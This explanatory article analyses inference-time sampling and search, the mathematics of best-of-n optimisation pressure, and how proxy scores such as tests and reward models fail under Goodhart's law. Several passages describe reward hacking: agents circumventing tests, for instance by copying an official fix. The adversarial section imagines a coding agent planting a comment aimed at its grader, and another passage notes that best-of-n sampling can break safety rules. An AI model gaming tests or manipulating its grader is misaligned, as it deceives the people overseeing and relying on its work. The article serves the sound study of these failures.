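# Optimisation pressure from sampling and search at inference, and narrow proxies versus broad goals

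## Sampling, search and the objective being optimised

Inference is the stage at which a trained AI model produces output for its users. In the earlier stage, training, a developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A language model usually gives a different answer each time it runs on the same question, because it assigns probabilities to possible next words and draws from them at random. This allows a simple kind of optimisation without further training, which is to run the model many times, score the answers and keep the one that scores best. Search is a more elaborate version in which a program scores unfinished answers and extends the promising ones. Both methods can improve results a great deal, but they rely on a score that rarely captures everything people want from the answer.

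A programmer asks a coding model for a function that merges two customer databases. The model writes one program, which may not work. She then has it write a thousand, runs each against a set of tests, and keeps the program that passes the most. The model that generates the programs, before any selection, is the *base model*, and each complete program is a *candidate*. The programmer's *true objective* is code that will merge any records her company is likely to feed it and that her colleagues can maintain. She can't measure this directly, so she uses a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in, which here is the number of tests passed. Her test suite is a *verifier*, a procedure that accepts or rejects an answer, or scores its correctness. Software that checks every step of a mathematical proof is another. Summaries and advice come with no such tests, so developers often train a *reward model* on human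 or AI preferences to give any answer a numerical score. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n candidates and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

Written out, the programmer's rule is short. Each test pairs an input Iⱼ with the output Oⱼ that a correct program should produce. The score of a program C is

S(C) = Σⱼ 1[C(Iⱼ) = Oⱼ],

where the bracket counts 1 if running C on Iⱼ gives Oⱼ and 0 if it does not. She keeps the C with the largest S. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) uses the same rule in a setting where the model also writes the tests: M of them for each of its N programs, with every program running against the whole pool of N × M. The rule then helps only if the tests are sound, so that correct programs pass them, and discriminating, so that incorrect ones fail. Nothing in S refers to inputs outside the tests, or to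 whether anyone can read the code.

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a selection procedure shifts outputs towards a high proxy score, compared with the base model. Researchers often gauge it by the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the distribution of selected outputs has moved from the base model's, in nats. For best-of-n sampling, this divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

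### The selector sets the objective

Sampling many candidates creates optimisation pressure only when the choice among them depends on their content, and it pushes towards whatever the selection criterion rewards. If a programmer generates a thousand programs and picks one at random, that program is as likely to be correct, or to hide a bug, as if she had generated only one.

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) splits the value of repeated sampling into *coverage*, the fraction of problems with at least one correct candidate, and *precision*, the ability to pick that candidate out. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, an open model produced a fix that passed the repository's tests for 15.9% of problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. On competition-style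 mathematics problems, which had no automatic checker, coverage for a small Llama model rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. But when majority voting or a reward model chose the final answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, so these methods mostly failed to select a correct answer even though nearly every problem had one among its samples.

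In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the selector unusually well by applying several selection rules to the same candidate programs. An open-weight model wrote 5,000 programs for every subtask of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students that allows 50 submissions per problem. Most of the rules first grouped programs that gave identical outputs on a set of test inputs. The most successful rule then took one program from each group and had the same model judge them in pairs in a tournament.

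| Rule for choosing submissions | Contest score (out of 600) |
|---|---|
| Longest written reasoning | 277 |
| Largest group of identical behaviour | 300 |
| Random | 300 |
| Agreement with the majority's outputs | 314 |
| Tournament judged by the model | 447 |

Only the tournament reached a gold medal. The random rule still involved some selection pressure, because the official grading counts the best submission for each subtask. A gap of 23 points on six problems may be noise, and is too little evidence to conclude that long reasoning is a bad sign. Picking each group's representative by length of reasoning did better than picking it at random, by 447 to 406. A criterion can therefore help choose within groups formed by another rule, even if it is useless across the whole pool.

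Choosing among repeated samples can fail because the selector cannot identify a correct candidate or because no candidate is correct. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) measures these failures separately. Its selector sees some of the tests for a programming task and picks among the candidates that pass them, and held-out tests then grade the choice. The visible tests are the proxy, and the held-out tests stand in, imperfectly, for the true objective. On the benchmark BigCodeBench, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 62.7% with eight attempts and this selector, while a model with 32 billion scored 56.6% with a single attempt. A compressed version of the smaller model, given 50 attempts, scored 67.9% with the benchmark's visible tests but 53.5% with tests it wrote itself. Many correct and incorrect programs behaved identically on the self-written tests, so no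 rule based only on those results could have distinguished them. On another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, 57% of the tasks had no correct program even among 500 attempts.

Practical systems often apply several selection steps in sequence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (May 2025) reports "high compute" scores for Claude Opus 4, obtained by sampling several attempts in parallel, discarding patches that broke the tests visible in the repository, and using an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. With this method, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 bug reports, rose from 72.5% to 79.4%. A flaw in either the tests or the scoring model could still let a bad patch through.

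A person who keeps pressing "regenerate" is also selecting among samples, and regenerating an answer twenty times applies real optimisation pressure. The criterion is whatever makes the person stop, and nobody has written it down. For a long technical answer, it may be that the text reads well on a quick look. OpenAI notes in an explanation of best-of-n sampling that even human preferences can fail to measure what people really care about.

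### Two meanings of "the model's objective"

When people say that a model "optimises for passing tests", they may mean that someone scores its outputs by whether they pass, or that the model itself aims to pass tests and chooses its steps because they lead to that result. Either can be true without the other. In the programmer's case, the tests are run only after the base model has finished writing, and the model need not have seen them. The program she keeps may still look as though it was written to pass those tests, because she discarded the ones that failed.

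An external score can be measured by running the tests, but a model's aim has to be inferred from its behaviour, usually by asking what the model would do differently if it had that aim. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) gives a worked example from training, in which code models were rewarded for passing test suites with gaps in them, using a method that compares groups of attempts at the same problem. In 12 to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so all the reward in those groups went to incorrect code.

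If the models had been learning to exploit the gaps, such programs should have become more common during training, and perhaps settled into a few reliable tricks. The researchers detected no such increase. On the largest persistent gap, all 55 programs they had verified as wrong were distinct, and a targeted scan found no signs of deliberate hacking. Training changed how often existing kinds of error appeared among the accepted programs, but not the kinds themselves. This part of the study was exploratory and covered only limited training, so it does not rule out that a longer run would teach exploitation. It does show that a score can favour wrong code throughout an experiment without any visible sign that the model has adopted the aim of getting around the tests.

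### Pressure in training and pressure at inference

Developers can optimise for the same proxy during training or at inference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimised against the same kind of reward model by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because training changes the weights, it affects every later answer, including answers that nobody scores. Selection at inference leaves the weights unchanged and affects only the answer it picks.

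Selection cannot return a correct program that the base model never writes, so coverage is the upper limit on its performance, as *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) points out. Updating the weights can raise that limit by changing what the model generates, but the same update can also reinforce a wrong answer that many samples happened to share, and carry the error over to other problems.

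Selection can be effective within its limits. OpenAI found that its question-answering model WebGPT did better when it returned the best of 64 answers than it did after reinforcement learning. Part of the reason may be that 64 attempts could browse many more web pages than one.

The larger practical difference between training and inference is who can apply the optimisation pressure. Changing the weights requires access to them and some skill in training, while applying pressure at inference requires only the ability to sample again and a way to choose among the outputs. Commercial products now sell this as a setting. With OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), released in July, a user could select "max", which gives the model more time to explore alternatives, run checks and revise, or "ultra", which by default coordinates four agents working in parallel. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of complex command-line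 work, the flagship model scored 88.8%, and 91.9% with the ultra setting.

Results depend on how much computation a model gets and how the model uses it, so *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluators report capability as a function of that computation instead of as a single number. The same reasoning applies to failures. A developer who has checked the quality of single answers knows little about the answer a customer will get by generating ten thousand and keeping the one that a scoring model, which the developer has never seen, rates highest.

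### Goodhart's law, over-optimisation and reward hacking

Concern about relying on proxies predates machine learning. The economist Charles Goodhart raised it in a paper on British monetary policy for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the first reference to *Goodhart's law*. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on university audits, *‘Improving ratings’*. *Goodhart’s Law*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where much early discussion of AI alignment took place, illustrates the law with the story of a Soviet shoe factory. The number of shoes had been a fair guide to the factory's output, but once managers graded the factory on that number, it switched to making large numbers of tiny shoes.

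A proxy can be poor even when nobody has optimised hard against it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared automated tests with the judgement of people who maintain the software. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, without being told which patches came from an AI. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for the same maintainers accepting only 68% of the human patches that their projects had actually merged. Some of the rejected patches were just untidy, while others broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. The result shows a large gap between passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers, but it is a poor guide to what the agents could have managed with feedback, because they had no chance to respond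 to review as a human contributor would.

*Over-optimisation* is the range in which a higher proxy score comes with a lower value on the true objective. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define it more broadly, to include the point at which further optimisation merely stops helping. The flat results that Brown and colleagues got from majority voting and reward models would count under this broader definition but not under the narrower one. To detect a real decline, an experimenter has to vary the optimisation pressure and measure quality independently of the proxy. Gao and colleagues optimised against smaller reward models trained to imitate a large one, and treated the large model's score, the *gold reward*, as the truth. The gold reward rose at first and later fell.

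*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats it as a special case of the false positive, a wrong solution that passes the tests. Ordinary false positives pass because the tests are incomplete, whereas in reward hacking the agent actively circumvents the test, for instance by submitting the official fix it found on the internet. The distinction helps explain a failure, but a selector that uses only test results cannot make it. If one of the programmer's thousand candidates passes every test by luck and another by cheating, both get the same test results as the program that works.

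All the proxies so far are *narrow*. They score a limited feature of one output or task, such as the tests a program passes or the rating a reader would give a summary. A *broad goal* concerns wide, long-run states of the world that many kinds of action can serve, such as a company's growth or the health of a population. Researchers disagree about how much more dangerous harder search is when it serves a broad goal instead of a narrow proxy.

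## How much optimisation best-of-n sampling applies

Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates independently from the base model for the same prompt, and n is its only setting. A short calculation therefore gives the optimisation pressure for any n before any outputs are examined. The calculation uses natural logarithms, so the pressure is measured in nats.

### From ranks to nats

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) starts by replacing outputs with ranks. It places every output the base model could give for a prompt on a line from 0 to 1, ordered from the worst proxy score to the best, and gives each a length equal to its probability. Drawing a candidate is then the same as picking a point on the line uniformly at random, and a candidate at 0.9 scores higher than 90% of what the base model produces. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps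 the one closest to 1.

The selected output ranks below t only if all n samples do, which happens with probability tⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the selected output's rank, n tⁿ⁻¹. A single sample's rank is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere, and n tⁿ⁻¹ is also the factor by which selection multiplies the chance of an output at rank t. With n = 64, that factor is 64 at the top and about 0.08 at rank 0.9. Only outputs in roughly the top 6% become more likely.

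The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this factor, taken over the outputs that selection returns:

KL = ∫₀¹ n tⁿ⁻¹ log(n tⁿ⁻¹) dt = log n + (n − 1) E[log t].

For a single uniform draw, −log t follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The winner has the smallest −log t of the n draws, and the smallest of n such values has mean 1/n. So E[log t] = −1/n, and

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

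A rule that sampled only from the top 1/n of outputs would apply exactly log n nats of optimisation. When n is large, best-of-n applies almost a nat less, because its best sample has a (1 − 1/n)ⁿ chance, or about 37%, of falling outside the top 1/n.

| n | KL (nats) | Average rank of the winner | Average top score if scores are normal (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.03 |
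| 16 | 1.8 | 0.94 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.985 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.999 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.99998 | 4.27 |

The winner's average rank is n/(n + 1). This is also the highest probability that the winner can have of beating one fresh draw from the base model on the proxy, because the fresh draw has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best of all n + 1 draws.

The KL formula appears in an appendix to Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and for some years researchers treated it as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. At most, selection returns the better output every time, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when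 the base model is unlikely to produce the same output twice among the n draws. It is therefore accurate for long answers, whose exact wording almost never recurs, but for a prompt like "What is the capital of France?" it was already loose at around n = 20.

Tied scores have a similar effect. Suppose 30% of the programs in the earlier coding example pass every test, and the programmer chooses at random among those that do. Her best-of-1,000 then diverges from the base model by about 1.2 nats, instead of the 5.9 the formula gives, because the test results can't distinguish between programs that pass every test. Plots of reward against KL that use the formula therefore overstate, if anything, how far best-of-n moves from the base model.

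### Why the top score rises slowly

Ranks leave open how much better the winner scores. If the base model's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a short argument in *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables* limits the average top score M. For any positive number a,

exp(a·M) ≤ E[exp(a · max zᵢ)] ≤ Σᵢ E[exp(a·zᵢ)] = n·exp(a²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality: because the exponential curve bends upwards, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. The second replaces the largest of n positive terms with their sum, and the third is a standard property of the normal distribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by a gives M ≤ (log n)/a + a/2. The right-hand side is smallest at a = √(2 log n), so

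M ≤ √(2 log n).

The true averages are a little below this bound, at 2.34 against 2.88 for n = 64 and 4.27 against 4.69 for n = 60,000. The bound also implies that an average top score of s standard deviations needs at least exp(s²/2) samples, which is 8 samples for two standard deviations, 91 for three, 2,981 for four and 268,338 for five. Adding 12 samples to 4 raises the average by 0.74, while adding 59,000 to 1,000 raises it by 1.03.

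Real scores may not be normally distributed. A count of tests passed can't exceed the number of tests, while a score that takes extreme values more often than a normal distribution will rise faster as n grows. These calculations cover only the proxy score, and how much of the gain carries over to the true objective depends on the proxy's errors.

### A limit on rare outputs

A developer may worry less about the average answer than about some rare kind of output, such as a program that silently deletes customer records. Let p be the probability that one draw from the base model is of that kind. Best-of-n can return such a program only if at least one of the n candidates is one. All n avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

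P(returned) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

The last step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The bound holds for any proxy, even one that is badly wrong or designed to favour the deletion. In the worst case, the proxy ranks the harmful kind above everything else, and the first inequality becomes an equality. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same limit for single outputs from an exact formula for the best-of-n distribution, which shows that no output becomes more than n times as likely as it would be in a single sample.

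If p is one in a million, the chance of returning such a program is at most 64 in a million with n = 64, and at most one in a thousand with n = 1,000. At n = 60,000 the exact bound is 5.8%, close to the 6% that np gives. Reaching an even chance would take about 693,000 candidates.

These are limits for one answer to one prompt. A service that answers a million prompts with best-of-1,000 could return about a thousand of these programs, where single draws would have produced about one. p also depends on the prompt. If a user finds a wording that raises it to one in a thousand, best-of-1,000 can return a harmful program up to 63% of the time. Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-n with a score that favours harmful answers is a known way to get models to break their safety rules.

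Limiting the KL divergence alone protects much less against rare failures than limiting n. Suppose the base model produces a certain kind of failure once in a million samples. A model trained to a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base model could produce that failure about 76% of the time, if training only made that kind of output more likely. Best-of-60,000 sampling has the same KL divergence, but would produce the failure at most 5.8% of the time.

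### Measuring many values of n from one pool

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to estimate how true quality changes with n, which draws one pool of N candidates and reuses it for every n up to N. This is better than running best-of-n many times at each n, which would be very wasteful at n = 60,000 because each run uses 60,000 candidates to produce one measurement.

Sort the pool by proxy score, from S₁, the worst, to S_N, the best, and consider every possible subset of n candidates. Candidate Sᵢ wins a subset exactly when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 candidates below it. The average true reward R of the winners, over all subsets, is therefore

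Σᵢ₌ₙᴺ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] · R(Sᵢ),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With a pool of four and n = 2 there are six pairs. The best candidate wins three of them, the second-best two and the third-best one, so their true rewards get weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Each subset is a fair sample of what best-of-n would have seen, which makes the estimate unbiased. It becomes noisy as n approaches N, because the top candidate has weight n/N and at n = N decides the result by itself. Experimenters therefore average over many prompts. Gao and colleagues used this estimator for their best-of-n curves.

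Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI compared best-of-64 sampling with reinforcement learning on WebGPT, using the same reward model for both. They started from a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that had learned to browse the web by imitating people. Human judges preferred its best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time. After reinforcement learning, they preferred the new model's answers to the original model's 58% of the time.

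The researchers suggested that best-of-n may have benefited from the extra browsing that 64 attempts allow. They also suggested that the reward model may have been more robust to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning, because its training data came mostly from the imitation model and from best-of-n itself. Reinforcement learning also needed tuning, which best-of-n did not. Combining the two added little, perhaps because reinforcement learning had made the model's answers less varied, leaving best-of-n less to choose from. The result is five years old and concerns one system on one task, so it is weak evidence about how the methods compare today.

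The 68% is low compared with the table. Judged by the reward model that picked it, a best-of-64 answer could beat a single answer up to 98.5% of the time. Part of that gap would remain even with a very good reward model, because people disagree with one another and small improvements are hard to see. The rest comes from differences between what the reward model scores highly and what people want.

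### How best-of-n relates to reinforcement learning

Developers who train against a reward model usually try to keep the trained model near the base model. In *KL-constrained reinforcement learning*, they maximise the average score minus a penalty β times the KL divergence, or equivalently cap the divergence. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, show that this problem has a single best solution. It multiplies the base model's probability for each output y by an exponential of its score r(y), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

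π*(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Reinforcement learning only approximates this *exponential reweighting*. Computing it exactly for a language model would mean summing over every possible continuation of the text, as Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

Best-of-n has the same form with a different reward. Its factor n tⁿ⁻¹ equals n·exp((n − 1) log t), so best-of-n is the exact solution when the reward is the logarithm of the candidate's rank and β = 1/(n − 1). Sessa and colleagues derive this equivalence, and Gui, Garbacea and Veitch (2024) reach essentially the same result in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*.

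Because only ranks matter, best-of-n ignores how far ahead the top candidate is. If a flaw in the reward model raises the top-scoring answer's score from 10 to 10,000, best-of-n returns that answer no more often than before, whereas exponential reweighting of the raw score would return it almost every time. The logarithm also makes best-of-n better at avoiding poor answers than at finding exceptional ones, because moving from the 1st percentile to the median adds 3.9 to the log-rank reward, while moving from the median to the top adds only 0.7. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these features make best-of-n harder to exploit than ordinary reinforcement learning, but only the limit on any one output's gain has been proved.

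On raw scores, the two methods coincide exactly only in a special case. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, for a single-step output with continuous scores, they coincide only if the logarithm of the rank rises linearly with the score, up to some maximum. For long outputs, the methods converge in more cases. Yang and colleagues proved this for a simplified model that draws each token, or piece of text, independently and adds up a reward for each. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the proof to tokens that depend on recent ones.

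Both proofs let n grow exponentially with the length of the output. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer needs about 22,000 samples and a 400-token answer about 485 million. The extended result also shows only that the divergence per token between the two methods shrinks to zero, so the total divergence over a long answer may not. This is a reason to expect the two methods to behave similarly, but it is little evidence of how best-of-16 behaves on a page of text.

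When scores are normally distributed, exponential reweighting with a KL divergence of s²/2 nats raises the average score by s standard deviations, and no method can raise it further at the same divergence. Best-of-64 uses 3.17 nats, for which the limit is 2.52 standard deviations, and it reaches 2.34. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) likewise finds, under strong assumptions, that best-of-n approximates exponential reweighting with a strength of about √(2 log n) divided by the spread of the scores. A softer variant of best-of-n, which chooses among the candidates at random with odds that favour high scores, gets closer to exponential reweighting as n grows.

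A training run does not necessarily behave like best-of-n at the same KL, so KL is a poor measure for comparing different methods. Nakano and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning of their largest WebGPT model at about 12 nats. Best-of-64 was at most 3.2 nats from its base model but did better with human judges.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-64 uses about 64 times as much compute as generating one answer, on every query. Developers can do most of that computation once by training a model to produce, in a single draw, the kind of answer best-of-n would have returned. The simplest way is to fine-tune the model on answers that best-of-n selected. Sessa and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, combined this with a second training signal that penalises the model for producing low-ranked answers.

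A model that perfectly imitates best-of-n is only as good as best-of-n, but the developer can repeat the process on that model. Taking the best of n draws from it is equivalent to best-of-n² from the original model. Sixteen rounds of best-of-2 thus correspond to best-of-65,536, or a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the original, although each round compares only two candidates at a time. In a summarisation experiment, models trained for only one round to imitate best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 soon stopped improving on the reward model's score, and stopped sooner for smaller n, while the model trained over repeated rounds kept improving. On Gemma 7B, an open-weight model, the repeated method reached higher reward for a given KL than ordinary reinforcement learning did at any of four penalty strengths. Google DeepMind used the method to train the released Gemma 1.1 models.

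Repeated rounds of best-of-n training remove the practical obstacle that kept n small. Twenty perfect rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,048,576, which can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to as much as 65%. Real training is also imperfect, and changing the weights can alter answers that were never compared during selection, so the np bound no longer strictly applies to the trained model. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n eventually leads to over-optimisation. However, Gui and colleagues report that their imitation method won a high share of comparisons while barely changing aspects of the answers that it was not meant to affect.

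A developer who still plans to sample many candidates at inference may do better to train the model with reinforcement learning that directly rewards the selected answer. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned the small model Gemma 2B on its own best-of-16 answers to mathematics problems. This improved its accuracy under best-of-n, but reinforcement learning of this kind improved it more. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a model trained this way learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, and takes more risks as n grows, because a poor attempt does little harm when the selector will discard it.

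## Why selecting the top score selects the proxy's errors

The top-scoring candidate in a large pool may be good, overrated by the proxy, or, in most cases, both to some degree. Even if a reward model is unbiased and overrates as many answers as it underrates, the overrated ones are more likely to be selected, so its errors on the selected answers are positive on average. How much harm this does depends on how common very large errors are and whether the proxy makes larger errors on bad answers than on good ones.

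Write a candidate's proxy score as

U = V + X,

where V is its true value, meaning how well it meets the true objective, and X is the proxy's error. The equation holds for any proxy, because it simply defines X as the difference between the other two. Assumptions come in only with the distribution of X.

### Normal errors

Suppose that V and X are independent and both follow normal distributions with mean 0. A candidate with proxy score u and true value v must have an error of exactly u − v, so the probability of each v, given u, is proportional to

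exp(−v²/2Var(V)) · exp(−(u − v)²/2Var(X)).

The product is another normal curve in v, and its mean is

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Best-of-n selects by U alone, so the winner's expected true value is the same fraction, Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)), of its expected proxy score. Gao and colleagues interpret this as optimisation being split between the true reward and the noise in proportion to their variances.

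With n = 1,000 and Var(V) = 1, the figures are:

| Variance of the error | Correlation of proxy and true value | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

The worst proxy gives the highest scores to the answers selected with it, so a developer who compared two reward models by those scores, on a common scale, would choose the worse one.

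The true value in the last column is 3.24 times the correlation. The multiplier grows with n, but the true value stays proportional to the correlation, so a proxy with a correlation of 0.45 always gives 45% of the true value that a perfect one would. At n = 60,000, the noisiest proxy's top-scoring sample has a true value of 1.91, up from 1.45. More sampling raises the true value by less than the scores suggest, but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues conclude that independent normal error cannot explain the rise and fall in their gold reward.

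### A rare error of ten points

Now suppose that true quality is still standard normal and the proxy is exactly right for 999 candidates in 1,000. The remaining one gets 10 points too many, whatever its quality, perhaps because it contains an odd string of characters that the reward model overrates.

| n | Chance that the pool contains a flawed candidate | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true quality |
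|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.2 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.7 | 1.37 |
| 2,600 | 93% | 10.1 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% | 11.5 | 1.50 |

If the pool contains no flawed candidate, the proxy picks the best answer. If it contains one, the proxy almost certainly picks that candidate, since an ordinary answer would have to be about ten standard deviations better to beat it. Errors occur at random, so the chosen answer is then only as good as an average draw. At small n, most pools contain no flawed candidate, and true quality rises with n to a peak of about 2.29 near n = 140. Beyond that, flawed candidates are common enough to cancel the gains from sampling more.

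The recovery comes from pools with several flawed candidates. All of them have the same 10 extra points, so the proxy ranks them correctly against one another, and selecting the top score picks the best of them. A pool of 10,000 contains about ten flawed candidates, so best-of-10,000 performs about as well as choosing the best of 10 by true quality. Getting back to the peak would take roughly 56,000 candidates, 400 times as many as reaching it the first time.

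By the usual measure, this proxy is excellent. Its error has a variance of only 0.1, and its correlation with true quality is 0.95, far above the 0.71 and 0.45 in the examples with normal error, neither of which ever causes a decline in true quality. But the winner of 1,000 candidates has an average true quality of only 1.37, compared with 3.09 if the error were normal with the same variance. The correlation is computed over all candidates, so it mostly reflects ordinary ones, which best-of-1,000 hardly ever returns.

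The recovery also depends on the error being independent of true quality. If every flawed candidate instead had a true quality of −2, the winner's true quality would average about −0.1 at n = 1,000 and −2 at n = 10,000, and it would not recover at larger n.

### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways a proxy can fail under optimisation pressure, which they call variants of Goodhart's law. The normal case is the *regressional* variant, in which selecting for an inexact measure also selects for its noise. They regard it as unavoidable. If a reward model has learned from hurried and inconsistent human ratings, it will score some answers slightly too high by chance, and best-of-n will favour those answers.

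In the *extremal* variant, the relation between proxy and goal changes at extreme scores. The proxy may have been a simplified fit that only worked in the ordinary range. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where the longer ones were always better. The model learns to reward length, and selection then favours answers so long that the extra text no longer improves them. Alternatively, extreme scores may come from a different process than ordinary ones. This happens with the ten-point error, where a candidate that scores 2 almost certainly deserves it but one that scores 10 is almost certainly flawed.

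The *causal* variant arises when someone acts on the measure without affecting the goal. Suppose well-researched answers tend to cite sources and also tend to be right. A developer who instructs the model to cite five sources in every answer will raise the scores without improving the research behind the answers. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for interventions like this one, so sampling answers and choosing among them doesn't qualify. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, to include a reward model that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long, and they expect the effect to look much like the regressional variant.

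The *adversarial* variant needs a second agent with its own goals. A coding agent might add a comment addressed to the model that will grade its program, or a website owner might plant text that makes any answer quoting the site score well. Manheim and Garrabrant also include incentives that backfire in this variant, such as the bounty on dead cobras that supposedly led people in colonial India to breed cobras. Training a model to earn a score resembles offering a bounty more than best-of-n does, because training can change the model's aims. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold once models could.

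The categories overlap, and they are more useful for explaining a failure afterwards than for predicting one. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their experiments mainly to the extremal variant, but they inferred this from the shape of the curves and did not inspect the errors.

### Why the tail of the error matters

Whether selection keeps working at very high scores depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and *light-tailed* otherwise. For example, a power law in which that chance falls like 1/x³ is heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

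Compare two candidates with the same proxy score u, one with a true value of 3 and the other with a true value of 0. The better one needs an error of only u − 3, and the other needs the full u. If V is standard normal, true values near 3 are about 90 times rarer in the base model than true values near 0. A high score favours the better candidate by the following factors:

| Error distribution | Factor at u = 10 | Factor at u = 100 |
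|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | about 10¹¹ | about 10¹²⁸ |
| Laplace (exponential tails), scale 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Power law, density falling as 1/x⁴ | 4.2 | 1.13 |

If the proxy's error is normally distributed, an extreme score is overwhelming evidence of quality. If the error has exponential tails, the evidence stops getting stronger as the score rises, and the true value levels off. If the tails follow a power law, the evidence fades, because an error of 100 is hardly less likely than an error of 97, and the top-scoring sample is no better than an average one, however high its score.

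Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the corresponding results for best-of-n when true values are bounded and the error is independent of them. As n grows, the winner's true value approaches the highest possible value under normal error, a plateau between the average and the maximum under Laplace error, and the base model's average under heavy-tailed error. They also show that true quality never declines as n grows if the error's density is *log-concave*, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. Normal and Laplace errors meet this condition, but the ten-point error does not because its distribution has two separate peaks. Although that error is bounded, and so as light-tailed as an error can be, true quality falls from 2.29 to 0.88 before it recovers. Light tails guarantee a good outcome only as n goes to infinity, so they don't rule out a decline at the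 finite n used in practice.

The opposite mistake is to treat a rising curve as evidence about larger values of n than the experimenter has tried, when it is no such evidence. Gui, Shao and colleagues ran simulations with up to 512 candidates, using errors from Student's t-distribution, whose tails get lighter as its degrees of freedom increase. Errors with 6 degrees of freedom or fewer led to a decline at every correlation they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, the curve was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory guarantees that it eventually turns down.

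### Weak and strong forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* form of the law, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless, from a *strong* form, in which it is harmful. They examine how the measure correlates with the goal among the top fraction α of candidates, which resembles best-of-n with n = 1/α. With normal error, the correlation tends to zero extremely slowly as α shrinks, and the goal keeps improving. With a uniformly distributed goal and exponential error, the correlation reaches exactly zero and the goal stops improving.

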